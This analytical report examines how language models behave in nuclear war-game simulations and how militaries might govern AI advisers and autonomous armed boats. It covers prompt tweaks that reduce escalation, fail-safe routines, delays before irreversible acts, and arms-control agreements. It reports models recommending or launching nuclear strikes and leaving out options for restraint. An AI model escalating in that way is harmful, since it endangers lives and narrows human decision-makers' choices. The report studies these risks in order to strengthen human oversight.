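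Most of these studies also lack human players for comparison. No people played the scenarios in Payne's study, although the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the models used nuclear weapons earlier and more often than people did in the same scenarios. Payne instead compares the models with history, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. That is a demanding standard for any game, since some human groups in Schneider's crisis games also launched nuclear attacks. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares models with students at American universities who had played the same four simulations after a short briefing. A student baseline is better than none, though students may not make the same choices as ministers or generals.

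Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue more broadly that a war game is a way to study human judgement, so a game between models provides data about models and very little about how people would fight a nuclear war. They also think the models' escalation is unsurprising. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which is mostly about threats and resolve, and from official statements that try to deter others by exaggerating a state's willingness to use nuclear weapons. The private discussions in which officials doubt those threats rarely reach the training data.

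This is a strong objection to using such games to predict wars, but it matters less to a headquarters choosing an AI adviser, which needs data about the models. Panda and Reddie's explanation of the cause is plausible but untested. If they are right, an adviser built on these models would have the same bias. They suggest that strategists should write more about how to tolerate defeat and end wars.

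Payne anticipates the objection that the models behaved as they did because of his Cold War setting. He replies that each model played both states and kept its own style, so the setting did not determine the results. This reply is convincing for the contrast between Claude and GPT-5.2, but less so for Gemini, which Payne calls "the Madman". Several of the statements he quotes as evidence of Gemini's preference for unpredictability come from games in which it was briefed to be an unpredictable leader.

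More realistic scenarios may produce different results. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes simulations of a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war in 2035. He supplied a model with military doctrine and historical cases, and required it to weigh escalation against restraint. Nuclear weapons were usually used when one side was about to lose the conventional war, and their use tended to stay limited. Keay says his exercises with human players led to similar conclusions. However, asking a model to consider restraint at every step probably makes restraint more likely, so his results partly reflect his instructions.

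### Attempts to make models escalate less

That suggests an easy remedy. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran Rivera and colleagues' peaceful opening scenario with one small model, Mistral 7B. They chose it as a hard case because its developer had done little to train it against harmful answers. Each action had a score, from −2 for a step such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. They then tried several changes that any user could make, running each ten times.

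| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Asking the model to weigh its aims against the risk of a bad reaction | 4.61 | 28% |
| Making its answers much less random | 3.33 | 48% |
| Asking it to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

With a request to think about de-escalation, tension still rose over the 14 days but ended about 40 per cent lower than without it. The request also eliminated nuclear attacks, although the ten unmodified runs had included only about six in total. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation helped much less, with a reduction of about 8 per cent.

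Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They show that some of the escalation in earlier studies came from careless set-up. But they did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a government that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. A commander needs an adviser that avoids needless escalation without recommending surrender. They also tested only one small model in one scenario, which is not enough to show that the same sentence would restrain a larger model in a game with a deadline.

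Touchent found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when already winning, launched in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. To find out why, Touchent kept the English prompt and told the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. The Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral harm and human lives, which the prompt did not. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons includes more about the memory of their victims.

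Changing the language would be a poor safeguard, because five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched less often in Japanese but more often in French and Portuguese. The experiment is more useful as a warning that small changes to a prompt can have large effects. Adding an instruction to write out its analysis in English raised Claude's launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent, and a developer could easily add such a line to an agent expecting it to affect only the format.

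Training may have a deeper effect than prompts. Elbaum and Panter note that the most escalatory model in the study by Rivera and colleagues was GPT-4-Base, the only one that had not been trained on human feedback, a process in which people reward the answers they prefer. Payne suspects that the same kind of training explains GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended games, and its efforts to limit its targets even when it did use nuclear weapons, but he admits that he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would train two copies of one model differently and put both through the same crises, with and without deadlines.

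### What the results mean for an adviser

Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* likewise argues that governments are unlikely to hand over the choice to launch, and that the danger is how AI affects the people who make it. The benchmark is closer to an advisory role than Payne's games are, because the models in it had to make recommendations.

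A model's rare, extreme errors matter less when it advises than when it decides, because officers can reject its proposals. If a model made 50 decisions alone, with a 1 per cent chance of ordering a disastrous attack each time, the chance of at least one such order would be about 39 per cent. If it only advised, and officers rejected 95 per cent of such proposals, the chance would fall to about 2.5 per cent.

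People would probably reject a proposal to destroy a city, but they are less likely to notice that an option is missing. If a planning agent behaves like the models in Payne's games, it might offer a president five ways to apply pressure and no way to give ground. It might never have suggested Kennedy's secret concession to remove the missiles from Turkey. Staff can ask the agent to include concessions among the options, but they have to remember to do so.

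Unstable answers pose a different problem when a model acts as an adviser, because an officer who asks once sees one confident recommendation and cannot tell that another run would have produced a different one. Asking five times would reveal the disagreement, which is a useful sign that the decision is close. Agreement between runs is less informative than it seems, since Gemini was the most consistent model in the benchmark's escalation scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

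The differences between countries could matter if military staffs use a model to predict an enemy's actions. A model that readily recommends nuclear threats when it advises North Korea might also overestimate how readily North Korea would make them. American officers who believed its forecast would have more reason to strike first. The benchmark did not test predictions, so this is only a possibility.

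None of these experiments measured whether a model's advice changes an officer's decisions. Rivera and colleagues warned in 2024 that over-reliance could leave the agent in charge in practice. This is most likely when time is short, and GPT-5.2 was also most aggressive in those of Payne's games that had deadlines.

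## Measures aimed at escalation: tests, limits on authority and agreements

A navy can choose its own AI model, write careful prompts and train its officers, but it cannot do any of this for its rival. Whether a crisis gets worse depends partly on how the rival's systems react and how the rival's leaders interpret what they see.

### How two safe systems can start a fight

Suppose a navy builds an armed uncrewed boat that never fires first. If another vessel comes within 500 metres, the boat turns to face it and tracks it with its gun radar, in case it has to defend itself. Testers run 1,000 approaches, and the boat follows its rules every time. A rival's boats fire only at a vessel that has begun an attack, but their software treats turning towards them with a gun radar on as the start of an attack. They also pass all their tests. When the two kinds of boat first meet at close range, the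 first navy's boat turns and tracks the rival's boat, which opens fire. Each government then has a record showing that the other side started the fight.

Neither boat is faulty, so neither navy would have found the problem by testing its own boat for longer. To find it, each navy would have needed the other's rules, which are secret.

A navy can still measure how much overreaction by a rival its own system can absorb. In the amplification model, an exchange of fire grows only if the product of the two sides' multipliers exceeds 1. If a boat responds with 0.8 times the force it perceives, the exchange will shrink as long as the rival's multiplier is below 1.25. If the boat responds with 0.5 times the force, the rival's multiplier can be anything below 2. But a boat that responds so mildly will lose more often if the attack is real.

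### Six requirements for a crisis

The general claims in an assurance case mostly concern whether a system does its job. A force that expects to use agents in a crisis needs further requirements, some of which are supported by published proposals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends risk-based approval tiers, independent review, audit logs and tests of how people work with the system for high-risk uses such as military decision support. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) warns that commanders under pressure may receive machine-generated menus of options that leave out creative solutions. He also argues that nuclear states should give up plans for prompt retaliation.

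The rest are inferences from the ways crises worsen, though others may have proposed something similar.

| Requirement | Danger it addresses | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tests against simulated opponents with unknown rules | Systems that react badly to each other | Inference |
| Authority that narrows as tension rises | A minor act that looks like an attack | Approval tiers come from the Federation of American Scientists; linking them to tension is an inference |
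| A safe behaviour when communications fail | A silent machine that nobody can recall | Inference from existing practice with drones |
| A minimum time before acts that are hard to reverse | Retaliation for an accident or false alarm | Kimball for nuclear weapons; an inference for others |
| Options for restraint beside options for force | Leaders who see only ways to apply pressure | Kimball describes the danger; the remedy is an inference |
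| Records that can show an act was an accident | An accident that looks deliberate | Audit logs come from the Federation of American Scientists; showing them to a rival is an inference |

### A boat that stops answering

Suppose a navy is patrolling near a rival's fleet during a dispute over an island. An AI agent directs the navy's twenty uncrewed boats, each armed with a gun. One night, a boat stops responding when it is 15 nautical miles from the rival's fleet and heading towards it at ten knots. The navy's duty officer cannot tell whether the boat's radio has failed or the rival is jamming it. The rival's officers see an armed boat that does not answer their calls and will reach them in 90 minutes.

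Months earlier, the navy could have prepared for this by having a separate team write programs to simulate the rival's ships and hide their rules from the boat's developers. One simulated frigate might match whatever force it meets, another might treat silence as hostile, and a third might underestimate its distance from the boat. The team would change the rules after each round so that the developers couldn't tune the boat to them. It would score how each encounter ended as well as whether the boat obeyed its rules. Directive 3000.09 already requires tests against an enemy who adapts, but mainly to show that the weapon still works as intended.

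If 60 encounters with 60 different opponents all ended without a shot, the team could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 20 opponents of that kind would end up fighting the boat. The real rival may be of a different kind, because the people who programmed the 60 opponents probably shared the same guesses about it. These tests also take intelligence staff away from other work. And they may produce a boat that gives way so reliably that a rival who notices can push it out of any patrol area.

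What the boat is allowed to do matters as much as how it behaves. In quiet periods, the navy might let the agent choose routes and follow foreign warships at two miles. Once the dispute began, the navy could keep the boats ten miles away, stop their guns from firing at ships and require an officer's approval for any course towards the fleet. An officer's order or an agreed event, such as a shot fired in the area, should trigger the change. If the agent judged the tension for itself, a false report could both mislead it and loosen its limits.

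A boat that has lost contact cannot receive an order to tighten its limits. The navy could solve this by making the tight limits the default and allowing wider ones only while an officer renews them every 30 minutes. A boat would then return to the tight limits within 30 minutes of losing contact, long before it reached the fleet. To test this, exercise controllers could raise the alert level without warning while jamming some of the radio links. If even one of 20 boats failed to keep to the tight limits, the controllers would have to find out why.

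Commanders will probably dislike this requirement most. Armed forces often give units more freedom to shoot as an attack becomes more likely, because a unit that waits for permission may not survive. Tight limits also require more officers on watch when officers are busiest. The navy could reduce these problems by letting the boats shoot down incoming missiles but not fire at ships.

The boat also needs a fixed routine to follow when it loses contact, and none of the obvious choices is safe. If it stops, it may drift into the fleet. If it carries on, it looks like an attacker. If it takes the shortest way home, it may cross the fleet's path. A better routine might lock the gun, switch on the lights, turn the boat away from the nearest warship, broadcast that it has lost contact and take it to a waiting point in open water. A simple program outside the agent should run the routine, because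 the agent itself may have failed.

Drones have long had routines for losing contact with their operators, and these sometimes fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost contact with its operators in Maryland. A software fault kept it from returning to base as programmed, and it flew into the restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control. Testers should therefore cut the link hundreds of times, at moments the developers did not choose, and sometimes jam satellite navigation as well.

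The military drawback is that an enemy with one jammer could clear twenty boats from a strait. A navy might accept this weakness in a crisis and load a different routine once a war began, but its rival could not tell which routine the boats were using.

Suppose the routine works, but a rival frigate finds the waiting boat and starts towing it away. At headquarters, a planning agent warns that the captured software would reveal how the other 19 boats behave. It recommends sinking the boat with a missile within ten minutes, which could kill sailors on the frigate. A rule could require a wait of at least 30 minutes between such a recommendation and any shot, except when the navy's own forces are under attack.

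The length of the delay should be based on measurements. If exercises show that a staff needs 12 minutes to reach the rival's commander and 15 to establish that the boat's gun was locked, a ten-minute rule would achieve little. The navy may lose the boat's secrets while it waits, and a rival that knew the rule could try to finish its move within the half hour. The exception for forces under attack makes the rule tolerable but also weakens it, because the officers who most want to shoot may be the ones who judge whether an attack has begun.

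Half an hour will not help much if the agent, like the models in Payne's nuclear games, never suggests a concession. The headquarters could require it to describe at least two options for restraint in the same detail as the options for force. For example, the agent could propose asking for the boat back, or offering to move the other boats further away in return.

Restraint has worked in a similar case. In December 2016 a Chinese naval crew took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea, near the ship that was about to recover it. The United States demanded it back through diplomatic channels, and China returned it five days later.

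To find out whether the added options change decisions, researchers could give two groups of officers the same incident and show only one group the options for restraint. They would need about 90 officers in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 70 per cent in the share who chose restraint. Experts should also judge whether the options are realistic, since an agent could satisfy the rule by offering two that no commander would choose. Requiring these options would probably burden military operations less than the other requirements, adding a minute or two of reading and some risk of steering a commander away from force when force is needed.

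In a worse version of the incident, the boat hits the frigate in the dark and kills a sailor. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite the policy analyst Chris Meserole's argument that it would be extremely difficult to calm a crisis after a rival mistakes an AI accident for aggression. They add that states usually resolve misunderstandings by offering evidence until they agree on an explanation. A government cannot convincingly promise that its AI will not fail again if it cannot explain why the failure happened.

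The navy would want to show when the link failed, what the boat's last orders were and whether its gun was locked, without revealing how the boat finds targets. The boat should therefore keep a separate encrypted log that the navy can release without the boat's other data. If the rival has the boat, the navy only has to send the key, and the rival can read the original log instead of a copy that the navy might have edited. A state that planned to stage an accident could still program the boat to write a false log, but the log would have to match what the frigate's own radar recorded.

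The navy could test such logs by giving outside analysts 40 of them from exercises, half from real failures and half from staged attacks. If the analysts sorted 30 correctly, compared with about 20 expected from guessing, the logs would be useful evidence but far from proof. The rival could also learn something about patrol routes and weak radio links from a released log, and the log might show that an officer did give the order.

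### Promises about nuclear weapons

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported human control over nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026.

| State | Occasion | Words |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National report, May 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" |
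| Britain | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| France | Joint paper with the US and Britain, August 2022 | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| Russia | National report, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" (unofficial translation) |
| China | Joint statement with the US, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
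| India | Speech in Geneva, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
| Pakistan | Submission to the UN | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" |

The list contains nothing from North Korea or from Israel, which has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Pakistan supported a principle and urged all nuclear states to endorse it, which is slightly weaker than a promise about its own weapons. However, it also endorsed the declaration of the 2024 Seoul summit on military AI.

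China did not sign that declaration, which called for human control over all actions concerning nuclear use, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Two months later, President Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden in Lima on a narrower statement. Renshaw and Hunnicutt, in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, quote the White House as saying that both leaders also stressed the need to consider the potential risks carefully. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) calls the statement helpful because it reduced concern that major powers might automate launches.

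The promises cover who decides much better than they cover the information that person receives. A president who ordered a launch because of a mistaken AI warning would still have complied with the 2024 statement. The American, British and French wording goes further because it includes "informing" the decision, but an officer reading an AI summary aloud to the president might satisfy it. According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), there is little clarity about what states mean by "human control" or "human in the loop".

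A leader could keep the promise by deciding to send a nuclear weapon that then travels without anyone controlling it. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed, according to SIPRI.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, and not only of the decision to launch. The resolution passed by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents, and China, India and Pakistan among those that abstained.

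Their opposition does not show that they want machines to control nuclear weapons. Some of it may be explained by the opening of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. The American delegation also complained that a resolution on military AI risked leading to centralised global control of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

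The United States and China have since discussed AI more broadly. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to set up a channel for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The owner of the silent boat would need such a channel, but it would help only if the other side answered. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

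Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), includes Xi's call to keep AI under human control but no agreement on military operations. Even the agreement Bessent described would not prevent much. It would not rule out strikes that people approve, such as the one on the school in Minab, and a single boat opening fire by itself would probably not count as a major operation.

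Several proposals would add detail to the nuclear promises. The European Leadership Network's *Networks Statement on Nuclear Fail Safe* (2026) urged the five nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to consider a joint statement committing them to prevent unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons. Kimball wants independent audits, regular reports by military officials on their use of AI, and technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation.

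Nuclear states are unlikely to let outsiders audit their command systems. They might more readily promise to check any AI warning against a separate sensor and to show leaders which sources an AI estimate used. Rivals could not verify these promises, but each state's engineers would have specific requirements to build to.

### Rules for meeting at sea

Rival navies have made dangerous encounters safer without inspecting each other's equipment. In the 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft regularly harassed one another, and some ships collided. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required their ships to stay clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals when manoeuvring nearby and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other's ships. The two navies exchanged information about incidents and met every year to review them.

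Naval officers generally credit the agreement with reducing dangerous incidents, though relations between the two countries were also improving when they signed it. It had practical advantages that would carry over to uncrewed boats: it covered behaviour that each side could see, it did not limit anyone's weapons, and it let officers discuss complaints privately. But it could not prevent deliberate clashes. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to drive them from waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

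The 1972 agreement also relied on captains, and the silent boat has nobody on its bridge to read a signal. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. It was one of several confidence-building measures they discussed, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation rather than limits on weapons. Others were marking machines to show how autonomous they are, keeping them out of certain areas and sharing information about how states test them. They also suggested strict human control of nuclear launches and a ban on uncrewed nuclear launch platforms.

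Under such an agreement, the boat might have to stay five miles from the fleet and show a particular light if it lost contact. The rival could tow it away without firing but would have to return it. The distance rule would probably be the most useful, because the rival could check it by radar. A light marking a boat as remotely controlled would not let the rival verify anything about its software. The United States and China have had non-binding rules for naval encounters since 2014, which they could build on.

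### Whether anyone could check an agreement on software

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, argue that AI researchers should take a leading role in arms control because its existing tools do not fit AI. Nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can similarly detect that an AI model would make a catastrophic decision.

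Software is hard to inspect for other reasons too. A navy could show inspectors one program and load another after they leave. Even if inspectors see the real program, they might miss rare situations in which it behaves badly. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that the treaty banning biological weapons is an unpromising precedent. After decades of negotiation, it still has no formal verification system, because governments and private companies both do the research, the necessary skills are widespread and most of the work also has civilian uses. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to verify.

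They want states to negotiate which parts of a system inspectors may see, such as its code, training data or logs, and they want researchers to develop tamper-resistant safeguards. They also propose monitoring the computing power that states use to develop military AI. They hypothesize that computing power is a better indicator of danger in military systems than in civilian ones, and they call for research to test this. The hypothesis may hold for large planning models. But monitoring computing power seems unlikely to help with the two boats that started a fight, because a rule about when to shoot takes a few lines of code and almost no computing power.

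Many agreements would not require anyone to inspect software. A fleet can measure how close a boat comes, whatever program steers it, and an inspector can see whether the boat has a gun. Fujimoto and Benz therefore go too far when they write that no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced if both sides used today's models, though that may be true of a promise about what a model will recommend.

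A stronger objection is that sharing rules can reveal weaknesses. If the navy tells its rival that a boat retreats when it loses contact, the rival learns that it can make the boat retreat by cutting off contact. The navy could share only the rules it wants the rival to know in a crisis and keep its sensors and wartime tactics secret. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, because the retreat rule is both the most reassuring one to share and the easiest to exploit.

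Chatham House suggests that states begin with a step that reveals less, in which one state tells the other how it interprets the risks of specific systems, including AI systems, and the other can comment or correct it. For example, a navy might say that it would treat any boat that turned on a gun radar as an attacker. The rival could then change its boats' behaviour before the two sides met, without handing over any code. Each side would still reveal something about its intelligence and its fears.

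Rivals may also cheat, for example by sending a boat to spy on the fleet and pretending it had lost contact. A state planning a surprise attack would ignore the agreement. But rules for encounters are meant to prevent accidents, which both sides usually want to avoid, and the fleet would keep its right to defend itself. Fujimoto and Benz add that a state has its own reason to want people in charge of a rival's weapons, because fully autonomous weapons could be more dangerous.

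The other side can also catch repeated cheating by counting how often boats go silent. Suppose each of the twenty boats genuinely loses contact once every 200 days on average. The fleet should then have about seven losses of contact in ten weeks. If failures are independent, four or more would occur in only about one week in 170. Such a week would give the other side good reason to suspect a trick, unless a storm or a jammer had cut off several boats at once. The navy would then have to release enough of its logs to show whether the losses were real.
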